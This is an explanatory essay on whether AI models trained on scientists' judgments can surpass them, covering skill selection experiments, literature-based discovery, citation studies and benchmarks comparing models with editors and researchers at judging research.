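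Replications offer a cleaner criterion because whether an effect reappears does not depend on how much anyone liked the idea. In prediction markets, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a published finding replicates, so the price pools their beliefs. Some of these markets have predicted replications well, so shared errors do not spoil every kind of scientific judgment. But whether a published effect is real is a narrower question than whether an idea deserves several years of work, and researchers can base their answer on existing data.

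### The missing correlation

None of these studies estimates ρ, the correlation between scientists' errors, for judgments about which research is worth doing. The experiments with authors' names come closest, because they measure a shift in many reviewers' verdicts that merit cannot explain. The studies of novelty measured lower scores from evaluators and late recognition, but the claim that the low scores were wrong is an inference. The studies of rejected papers and of leading scientists' deaths are further from an estimate of ρ, because they record what journals published and what researchers chose to work on, not how several people judged the same idea.

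A funder could measure the correlation between reviewers' errors directly by having several reviewers score each proposal independently, funding a random sample regardless of the scores, and later comparing each reviewer's score with what the project found. The 2009 stimulus allowed a partial test by funding proposals that NIH would otherwise have rejected, but NIH did not choose them at random, and the comparison again relied on publications and citations.

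## Combining knowledge from specialists in different fields

A model can outperform its experts by averaging out their different mistakes, and also by drawing on their different knowledge. Chemists may all hold the same wrong belief about ecology, but a model trained on both chemists and ecologists, who don't share that belief, can answer ecology questions as an ecologist would. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In the harder case, which they call skill generalization, no single expert can answer the question, and the model has to combine facts that different experts know.

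### Who writes about what

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. They write g(i|x) for the probability that an answer to question x in the training data came from expert i, so the model learns a weighted average:

f̄(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) · fᵢ(y|x)

For two experts, a and b, let rₓ(f) be the average reward that f earns on question x. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling from this average can outscore both experts only if

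E[(rₓ(f_a) − rₓ(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

The first bracket is how much better expert a is than expert b on the question. The second is how much more of the training data on that question comes from a than from b. Their product is positive on average when each expert tends to write more about the questions they answer better.

The model's lead over a is E[g(b|x)(rₓ(f_b) − rₓ(f_a))], because the model differs from a only when it answers as b would. Its lead over b is the same expression with a and b swapped. Both leads must be positive for the model to beat both, and adding them gives the condition.

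Suppose a test is half chemistry and half biology. A chemist gets 90% of the chemistry questions right and 30% of the biology questions, and a biologist does the reverse, so each scores 60%. The table shows how a model at temperature 1 would score.

| Share of the text on each field that its specialist wrote | Left side of the condition | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.36 | 42% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
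| 80% | 0.36 | 78% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 90% |

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the model will outperform both experts. Suppose the chemist got 90% of chemistry questions and 70% of biology questions right, the biologist got 30% and 80%, and each wrote 80% of the text on their own field. The condition would still hold, but the model would score 78% overall, just below the chemist's 80%.

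Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if those who know the answer write enough about it. In the earlier example of ten specialists, the nine who specialized in other subjects shared a wrong belief and outvoted the one who knew the answer. If that specialist writes about the subject ten times as often as each of the others, the right answer makes up 10/19 of the text, or 53%, and a model that always gives the most probable answer gets it right.

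Self-selection doesn't favour expertise when the people who write most about a subject know little about it. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as likely examples, and notes that a language model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Sometimes an institution matches experts to the cases they know by assigning the work. He imagines a set of scans in which a paediatric radiologist labels the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels the animals'. A model trained on all the labels could outperform either radiologist, even though neither chose which scans to label.

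### Experiments with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested both routes on their network of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 fictional facts. They took its structure from real data and changed the names so that a pretrained model could not have already learned the answers. In one experiment, a model learned over 80% of the facts from 100 experts who each knew 20%. This tested denoising, because the experts wrote about everything equally.

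For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert an accuracy, s, in each cluster. Overall, an expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. When a fact came up, the expert wrote it down with probability

α · s + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts never write about a cluster they know nothing about. At α = 0.8, they write about such a cluster a fifth as often as one they know perfectly. A small language model trained on a million of these paragraphs came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

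The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1. Even at 0.8, experts could write mostly about subjects they didn't know, because there were so many of those. An expert who knew 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing about the rest would be correct in only about 5% of what they wrote.

Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions. The arithmetic above shows that selection can overcome a shared misconception, but the experiment does not really test this, because they describe its wrong facts as substitutions of one entity for another of the same type, with no shared wrong answer built in.

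In the generalization test, each expert knew one cluster and made no mistakes. The questions required two steps, such as naming the head of government of the place where a fictional character died. One expert knew where the character died, and another knew who governed the place. The training data included 80,000 two-step facts to teach the format, each of which a single expert could have worked out.

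| Method | Accuracy on questions that span two experts |
|---|---|
| Shortcut that joins no facts | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Standard training with more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate answer first | Over 60% |

The model had learned almost all the individual facts, so its failures came from not combining them. If it writes down the place of death first, the question becomes two easier ones, each of which some expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection.

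They also explain why a model would learn to join facts. It could memorise every two-step answer separately, or it could store only the single facts and learn to chain them. Chaining is simpler once the two-step examples in the training data outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed amount, which reflects the added complexity of learning to chain. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so unless that amount is large, a learner that always preferred the simplest solution would have answered nearly all the questions, whereas the real network answered a third. Its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added examples, but specialists can supply only a limited number.

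Joining facts also requires an assumption about how they fit together. In one of Cunningham's examples, a field yields 10 tonnes of grain with fertiliser and irrigation. One farmer knows that it yields 8 without fertiliser, and another that it yields 7 without irrigation. A model that has learned from both can predict 5 tonnes without either, which neither farmer could have worked out alone. But the prediction is right only if the two effects add together. If crops without water gain nothing from fertiliser, the yield without either is still 7.

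Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is artificial and that their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model gains an ability that none of its sources had. Every correct answer in their experiments followed from facts already in the network. Each question also indicated which two facts to connect, whereas a scientist usually has to find out which facts are worth connecting.

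### Facts that nobody has put together

Connected facts are increasingly known by different people. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2008) argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has to study longer or specialise more narrowly. He tested this on US patents. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the 1990s, and inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely each decade to change fields between patents. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about eight months a decade.

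One of his examples is the microprocessor. The two engineers who conceived its architecture did not know how to turn it into a working chip, and according to the account he quotes, probably only one person in the world did. Language models have less need to specialise, because they can train on the literature of every field.

The best-known attempt to exploit this situation was made in 1986, without AI. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical articles. One set showed that people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together. The other showed that fish oil reduces both the thickness and the clumping. The two sets did not cite each other, and nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment. *Conceptual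 biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains the general method, now called literature-based discovery. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, there may be a link between A and C that nobody has noticed. Swanson found several more such links, including one between magnesium and migraine.

Doctors at Albany Medical College then ran a randomised trial of fish oil in 32 patients, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). After six weeks, the fish-oil group could withstand the cold for a median of 46.5 minutes before an attack, up from 31.3. At a later visit, the doctors could no longer induce an attack in 5 of the 11 fish-oil patients who had the primary form of the condition, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

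Swanson (1989) cited the trial as support in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The support is modest because the difference between 5 of 11 and 1 of 9 could easily be chance. The doctors give a p-value of 0.05 for this comparison, but an exact test on the same numbers gives about 0.16. Still, Swanson had found a treatment worth testing in a field where he had no expertise, solely by combining what others had published.

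### Unusual combinations and citations

Larger studies have tested whether work that combines distant knowledge tends to succeed. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, and compared how often each pairing occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pairing was more common than the typical pairing in half of all papers. It counted as having some unusual pairings if roughly the rarest tenth of its pairings occurred less often than chance would predict. The table gives the share of papers that reached the top 5% by citations within eight years.

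| | Some unusual pairings | No unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional overall | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The most successful papers combined very familiar material with something unusual. Pairings between disciplines were not necessarily unusual, since 60% of them were at least as common as chance would predict.

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built a model that predicts which combinations of keywords and which combinations of cited journals will appear in the next year's papers, then measured how unlikely each real paper had been. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were four times as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10% by citations. Papers with surprising combinations of keywords were twice as likely, and papers that were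 surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half of them reaching the top 10%.

Shi and Evans also compared ways of combining fields. Researchers with unusually varied careers did somewhat better than average, as did teams with unusual mixtures of backgrounds. But the best predictor of a hit paper was an "expedition", their term for scientists from one field publishing a solution to a problem in a distant one. The papers that spanned the greatest distance between fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits.

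Neither study shows that combining distant fields causes success. Both include only published papers, and Shi and Evans expect the pattern to depend on how sceptically reviewers treat surprising work, since only the strongest examples may get published. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* cites contrary evidence from a study of Dutch physics, in which programmes that published more outside physics had less impact, although the gap was smaller on relative measures of impact. The findings justify looking for ideas between fields, but they do not show that a typical idea found there is good.

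### Systems that propose cross-field ideas

Recent AI systems automate Swanson's search, and their hypotheses are then tested in the laboratory. The most thoroughly tested system is Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. It uses several agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them using web searches, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks them. The system then revises the hypotheses and repeats the process. It improves during a run through this extra computation, not through further training on scientists' judgments.

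Gottweis and colleagues tested it on three biomedical problems:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, it proposed existing drugs and drug combinations. Experts helped to choose among them, and several killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that would be realistic in patients.
- For liver fibrosis, it proposed new targets for treatment. Drugs acting on them reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of the human liver.
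- For antibiotic resistance, it had to explain how certain packages of DNA come to exist in many species of bacteria. It proposed that they attach themselves to the tails of different viruses, which is what a research group had already found but not yet published.

The leukaemia test most resembles Swanson's work because it connects what pharmacologists know about a drug with what cancer researchers know about a disease. But all three problems lie within biomedicine. Three successes achieved with experts' help also don't show how often the system's proposals fail. In the bacterial case, the researchers chose the question, so the system did not have to judge whether it was worth asking.

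It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from imitation. Gemini gained most of its knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote, and selection and generalization could occur during that training. But developers also train such models with rewards, and Co-Scientist adds searches, many written reasoning steps and expert advice. The experiment with fictional facts suggests that the written steps matter a lot.

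Other systems store the connections between fields explicitly. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system for studying how AI models work that uses a graph linking more than 43 million papers in 26 disciplines. Given a research question, it retrieves ideas from fields such as psychology and neuroscience and turns them into hypotheses and experiments that it can run on AI systems. This is a more ambitious way to combine fields than finding a new use for a drug, and the experiments are much quicker than a clinical trial. *Graph AI generates neurological hypotheses validated in molecular, organoid, and clinical systems* (2025) presents Proton, a graph-based system for research on neurological disease. Both systems get links between fields from the graph as well as from anything a language model learned by imitating text.

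### Judging work that falls between fields

Finding possible connections between concepts is easier than choosing which ones to pursue. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) built a graph of 123,128 scientific concepts from 58 million papers. Those concepts form about 7.6 billion pairs, of which only about 168 million had appeared together in the title or abstract of a paper. A system could propose any of the other 7.4 billion, but most would be worthless, so its usefulness depends on how well it chooses among them.

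Gu and Krenn used a language model to propose projects that each combined the work of two researchers, and 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated how interesting 4,451 of the ideas were. The average rating was 2.4 out of 5, and a quarter of these ideas got a 4 or 5. Ratings tended to fall as the distance between the two researchers' fields grew, with a correlation of −0.22.

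The more distant projects may have received lower ratings because they were worse, or because the group leaders preferred ideas close to their own work. Gu and Krenn say that their design cannot separate a dislike of interdisciplinary work from a preference for one's own area. Whatever the reason, a model trained on these ratings would learn to mark down distant combinations.

The ratings are also incomplete because only one of the two researchers judged each idea, and that researcher might not be able to tell whether the half from the other's field was brilliant, routine or impossible. Gu and Krenn trained a small network on the ratings, and it distinguished a highly rated idea from a lower-rated one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did so 67% of the time without any of the ratings. The comparison is uneven, since GPT-4o was given the text of the proposals and the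 network only features of the graph, but it offers little evidence that a few thousand judgments teach a model much about such ideas.

Prizes are another hint that specialists undervalue work between fields. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine combined unusual keywords but drew on a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper, even though surprising mixes of journals predicted citations better. They argue that disciplinary communities give the awards and favour advances within their own fields. But part of the difference could arise because prize committees reward discoveries over tools. One of Shi and Evans's examples of a surprising mix of journals is a paper introducing a program for searching DNA and protein databases, which became one of the most cited papers ever because so many biologists used the program. Committees could pass over many such papers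 without misjudging them.

Skill selection needs someone with better judgment on the case in question, but there may be nobody qualified to judge the whole case. Suppose a chemist and a neurologist review a proposal for a new nerve implant coating, and each understands only half of it. The chemist is 90% confident that the coating can be made, and the neurologist thinks there is a 20% chance that it would help nerves heal. If each scores the whole proposal by the part they understand, the average score is 55%. But the project succeeds only if both parts work, and the chance of that is 18% if the two are independent. A model trained under a squared penalty to predict the reviewers' scores would learn to predict 55%.

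The error can go in the other direction too. The chemist may consider the coating routine and the neurologist may consider the medical problem familiar, so both give low scores to a combination that nobody has tried. In either case the two specialists together know enough to judge the proposal better, but the model can't combine their knowledge from their overall scores. If the funder asked each specialist only about the part they know, a model could learn the two judgments separately and multiply them.

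The selection condition may also fail in practice. In peer review, an editor or a programme committee decides who reviews each paper, which sets g(i|x). If a paper that applies physics to biology goes to a physics journal, its reviewers will mostly be physicists, even if the biology is its weakest point. A model trained on those reviews will judge similar papers as physicists do.

To generalize from one kind of judgment to another, a model would need examples of specialists weighing the demands of two fields against each other. The model trained on fictional facts had 80,000 examples that combined facts, and it still failed on most questions unless it wrote out the steps. Review records are unlikely to contain anything comparable for research judgment, and existing reviews of cross-field proposals may reflect the penalty for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues measured.

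A model's factual knowledge of several fields helps with parts of the judgment. The model can identify that an idea which looks new to chemists is standard practice in materials science, or that a neurologist has already published a result that rules the idea out. It may also help predict experimental results, as language models have done in neuroscience. But if the experiment works, someone still has to decide whether the answer was worth several years of effort, and two fields with different standards may have no settled view on this for a model to imitate.

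## Models compared with scientists' verdicts

Several research groups have tested how well language models predict scientists' verdicts on research, using journal placements, citations or expert ratings as the right answers. In one test, small models trained on such verdicts beat journal editors by a wide margin.

### Research pitches and journal tiers

That test comes from Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. In each of eight fields, experts sorted journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). A language model then condensed articles from these journals into pitches of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch gives the research question, the gap in existing knowledge, the approach and the claimed contribution, but leaves out the results, the authors and the journal. The task is to name the journal's tier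 from the pitch. All the test articles appeared after June 2025, and a quarter came from each tier, so random guessing scores 25%.

The team fine-tuned three small language models in each field on 2,094 to 5,593 other pitches, each labelled with its tier. This is imitation training, because the labels recorded only where journals had placed similar work, not whether the journals were right. The models scored close to 25% before training. Afterwards, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

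Management was the only field with a human comparison. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches each, and 174 junior researchers rated about 15 each. Eleven leading language models from March 2026 judged the same 120 pitches using a detailed rubric but no labelled examples.

| Judge | Accuracy on management pitches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading language models, average | 31.1% |
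| Best of the eleven (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Single junior researcher, average | 31.7% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Single editor, average | 36.2% |
| Majority of editors | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The majority figures exclude pitches with tied votes, leaving 89 of the editors' 120 pitches. On those 89, two fine-tuned models with their probabilities averaged scored 62.9%, compared with 41.6% for the editors, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). GPT-5.5, a newer general-purpose model, still scored only 27.1% in management and averaged 30.9% across the eight fields in May 2026.

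### Predicting the field's own verdict

This test scores predictions against the field's verdict, so the model beat experts at predicting what other experts had decided. It was trained on the journal system's decisions. That system scores 100% by definition, and the best model reproduced 59% of its decisions. The editors did not supply the model's labels, but attempted the same prediction without the thousands of labelled examples.

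The result also falls short of transcendence, which requires beating the best single expert. One editor placed all eight pitches correctly. An editor with the average accuracy of 36.2% would do that about once in 3,400 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with 48 editors. That editor may have had excellent judgment or recognised some of the articles.

Gong and colleagues argue that institutions hold a signal that individuals lack. Single reviewers are noisy, but a field selects and ranks work repeatedly, and its journal placements reflect a standard that no reviewer could fully put into words. This is plausibly a case of noise removal, since each placement is partly luck. The placements also contain information the editors in the test didn't have. Journals accepted these articles based on the whole paper, including its results, so a model can learn which kinds of idea tend to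 end in a strong paper.

The researchers warn that the models may also inherit the gatekeepers' biases towards incremental work and dominant approaches. Every pitch came from a published article, so the training data and the test both leave out ideas that no journal accepted or that nobody carried out.

### Why the editors scored so low

Editors normally judge whole manuscripts, but here they judged paragraphs that a language model had written about the manuscripts. The median editor also took only about 15 minutes, or just under two minutes per pitch. Excluding the ten who averaged less than a minute per pitch did not raise the majority's accuracy.

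Each pitch received only 3.2 editors' ratings on average, too few to remove much noise. The junior panel supplied about 21 ratings per pitch, and its majority vote scored 40.8%, while smaller groups of juniors, matched to the size of the editors' panels, averaged 36.1%. If editors benefit similarly from larger panels, a much larger one would have raised their score by several points, but not by the 18 that separated them from the best model.

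The scoring rule probably hurt them more. An editor who ranked every pitch correctly but placed each one a tier too low, except those already in the bottom tier, would score 25%, the same as guessing. Something like this seems to have happened, since the editors' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (a kappa of 0.05) but moderate on a statistic that gives credit for near misses (0.31). They roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The fine-tuned models were trained on 4,479 examples of where those boundaries lay.

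A side experiment supports this explanation. The researchers asked some of the models to pick the better pitch in each of 300 pairs of management pitches, so the task no longer required knowledge of the boundaries.

| Model | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 without the training | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 84.3% |

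Models that did little better than chance at naming a pitch's tier could pick the better of two pitches about three quarters of the time. Fine-tuning improved the small models by more than 30 percentage points on the four-tier task, but improved GPT-4.1 by only 8 points on pairs. Apparently, much of what the models learned from training was how to use the labels. Comparing the model with editors on pairs would be a fairer test of whether its judgment is better than theirs, but no editors judged the pairs.

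### Recognising the journal from the topic

A model could also do well by learning which subjects each tier's journals publish. In psychology, the field with the highest accuracy, the second tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, the third includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the fourth includes the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A model that learned to place pitches about happiness in the third tier and pitches about infants in the fourth would get many right without assessing their quality. In sociology, the bottom tier contains two tourism journals.

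The errors in economics fit this explanation. The best economics model was right 97% of the time when it assigned a pitch to the third tier, and 91% of the time for the bottom tier. These tiers include journals of economic history, population, agriculture and culture. The model was right only 64% and 48% of the time for the top two tiers, where general journals and leading specialist journals cover much of the same ground.

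Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models without the training would not score near chance. But those models were never shown how these researchers ranked the journals, and the labelled examples provide that information. The team set aside one version of its prompt because it named journals. Given that prompt, general-purpose models listed possible journals and matched each pitch to one by topic and style. A fine-tuned model outputs a single word, so its answers cannot show whether it does the same.

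This problem affects management less because more of its journals overlap in subject. But the *Strategic Management Journal* is in the top tier and the *Leadership Quarterly* in the third, so favoring strategy over leadership would still improve a model's score. The best model trained on management averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields, where models trained on the field being tested averaged 65.3%. A general sense of what makes a good question should have carried over better, though different fields may just have different standards.

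The fine-tuned models also seem to have relied on different cues from the editors. The pair of models and the editors' majority were both right on 24 of the 89 pitches and both wrong on 20, close to the 23 and 19 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A model that had only removed the noise from judgments like the editors' should have done better on the pitches the editors got right than on those they got wrong. This is only a hint, because noise in the editors' votes would weaken that pattern and 89 pitches is a small sample.

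A stronger test would compare pitches on the same topic from different tiers, or submissions that one journal accepted with submissions it rejected.

### Shorter pitches, older data and written reasoning

Three further experiments in management changed the input, the training data and the training method. In the first, models trained on full pitches judged summaries of 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model evidently didn't depend on the wording of the full pitch, but it may still have used the topic as a shortcut, since a short summary reveals that too.

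In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It scored 46.7% on the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones, though the older training set was also a quarter smaller. It rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional, which the team attributes to journals' rising standards. A model trained on a field's verdicts therefore goes out of date within a few years, although this one still scored above the editors' majority.

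The third used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for naming the right tier after it wrote out its reasoning. The model reached 40.3%, above the average for general-purpose models but well below the 55.0–59.2% of the models that learned directly from examples. Gong and colleagues conclude that this kind of judgment is tacit and that putting it into words does not help. GPT-5.5's results give this some support, since it did no better with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%).

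The reward may explain part of the shortfall. The model earned 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If it had no idea of the answer, it would earn an average of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.325 by naming an outer tier and 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 by naming a middle one. The reward would therefore favour middle tiers when the model was uncertain, but the test gave credit only for exact matches.

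### Predicting citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues used citations as the scientific community's verdict. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. Each pair contained two papers from the same field and about the same time, one with far more citations than the other. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one, and training rewards it for picking the more cited paper. Although this is reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on scientists' citations, so the model gets no separate signal of whether the research was correct or useful.

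On 1,000 new pairs, the best version chose correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. A pair counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period, it scored 83.1%, so what it had learned carried over to later research.

These tests compare Scientific Judge only with other language models, so they cannot show that it outperforms scientists. It also leads the strongest of those models, GPT-5.4, by only 1.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without training on the pairs, and it outperformed Scientific Judge in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%.

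TastyBench, a much smaller test from 2025, gave less encouraging results. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they were cited in their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. The papers were on similar topics and each had at least 20 citations, so they were much harder to tell apart than pairs chosen for a large difference in citations. TastyBench had no human baseline either, so researchers might have done just as badly.

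### Proposals for AI safety research

*TASTE* is the test closest to everyday research judgment, because it asks models to choose between proposals for research that nobody has done. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them independently rated the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

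Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The improvement from 53% to 68% thus compares all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Discussion did not raise agreement across all judgments. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but there were only about 70 comparisons at each stage, so the increase could be due to chance.

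Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments made after discussion, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the labels on an estimated 77% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 matched 60% at its highest reasoning setting, up from 48% at its lowest. Every other model was within the margin of error of guessing.

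Part of the shortfall comes from models not following the rubric. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more closely, against the rubric's instructions. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points.

Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Judging by their justifications, the models often used these examples to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked. This might predict that researcher's next choice, but it gives no reason to prefer one proposal over another.

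The human figure also needs careful interpretation. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers conceded that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. A commenter estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes per proposal, and argued that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

### What TASTE could not detect

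Each label in TASTE is one researcher's preference. A model that scored above 77% would predict these preferences better than other researchers do, but it might not be better at choosing research.

A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose every researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability g. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

g² + (1 − g)² = 0.77

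which gives g = 0.867. A perfect judge would then score about 87% on TASTE, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. Now suppose the researchers also share a prejudice that reverses their preferences on a quarter of the pairs. They would still agree 77% of the time, but the perfect judge would score only

0.75 × 0.867 + 0.25 × 0.133 ≈ 68%

and would look worse than the researchers. The same calculation applies to a model that had outgrown its teachers' mistakes. Fable 5's 60% is probably not a case of this, since its known errors include a plain failure to follow the rubric, but the score alone could not rule it out.

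The recorded discussions give a better idea of what a model could improve on. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. A model that interpreted proposals accurately and drew on a wide literature could avoid many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which only experiments can settle. In 21%, the researchers valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, and there may be no correct answer.

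### Correct but not important

Finance and accounting journals keep their referee reports confidential, but the papers they publish are public. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, used publication records to find out which parts of a model's review contain information. They had GPT-4o referee papers from finance meetings held in 2024, after its training data ended, and score each paper for originality, significance, correctness and clarity of exposition. They then checked which papers the top three finance journals published within two years.

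A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of those journals. The scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication there, but the scores for originality and significance did not, even when the model was given a published guide that stresses importance. The pattern was similar for 41 accounting papers and for GPT-5. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but can't judge its importance.

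The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. Only 18 of the 276 finance papers reached a top journal, so the margins of error are wide enough that a one-standard-deviation rise in GPT-4o's originality or significance score could still raise the odds of publication by about 40%. For GPT-5's significance score, the estimated increase was 48%, though this could be due to chance. In accounting, the null result is based on only five published papers.

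The study has no human baseline either. Referees might also have failed to predict these decisions from originality and significance, especially since a conference had already selected every paper. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that models' scores predicted acceptance at the ICLR 2026 conference less well than human reviewers' scores did. That comparison favours the reviewers, because their scores help determine which papers are accepted.

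*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) also found that models are better at coarse distinctions than fine ones. Several models, particularly fine-tuned ones, could use titles and abstracts to distinguish articles that experts had recommended from other articles, but they struggled to reproduce the experts' finer ratings.

### The five tests side by side

| Test | Training signal | Criterion | Human baseline | Result |
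|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Journal tiers of thousands of articles per field | Journal tier | Editors and junior researchers, in management only | Best model 59.2%, editors' majority 41.6% |
| Tong and colleagues | Citations for 720,341 pairs of papers | Which paper has more citations | None in the main tests | 82.7%, against 81.6% for GPT-5.4 |
| TastyBench | None beyond general training | Speed of early citations | None | Models predicted the ranking poorly |
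| Baig and colleagues | None beyond general training | One researcher's preference after discussion | Other researchers, 77% | Fable 5 60%, other models near chance |
| Lu and colleagues | None beyond general training | Publication in a top-three journal | None | Correctness and exposition predicted publication, originality and significance did not |

Only one of the five tests has both a model trained on verdicts and a human baseline. It is also the only one in which a model beat people, but the people had no comparable training. A fairer test would give editors some labelled pitches to study first, or have both the model and the editors judge pairs.

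### Newer models

Models released since these tests agree with experts more closely. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several models score 72 research ideas on qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. If the second figure is an average over individual experts, the formulas for noisy judges give GPT-6 Astra a correlation of 0.59/√0.57 = 0.78 with the experts' common opinion, compared with 0.75 for a single expert. With 72 ideas, that difference is too small to be meaningful. GPT-6 Astra was not specially trained on these experts' judgments, so a current general-purpose model can already stand in for one member of such a panel.

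Choosing questions still seems harder for models than designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' research ideas with the published work of the political scientist Jim Snyder. They found that the newest models design better studies than his but mostly fail to pick better questions. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news report on the test, that GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that clearly beat Snyder at choosing questions. Experiments can confirm whether a design works, as in the test that Sherburn (2026) describes in *TasteVal*, but the value of a question is much harder to check.

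### When the verdict becomes the yardstick

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations, which makes the community's verdict part of the definition. They then use Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Each proposal earns a reward equal to the share of rival proposals it beats when Scientific Judge compares them. As with the invented panel, a field's preference for fashionable work would carry over into the proposals.

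*IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar limitation. It gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, models came close to the communities' broad directions but were much further from their concrete approaches. This reasonably tests whether models think like researchers, but it would lower a model's score for proposing a promising approach that nobody in the field had considered.

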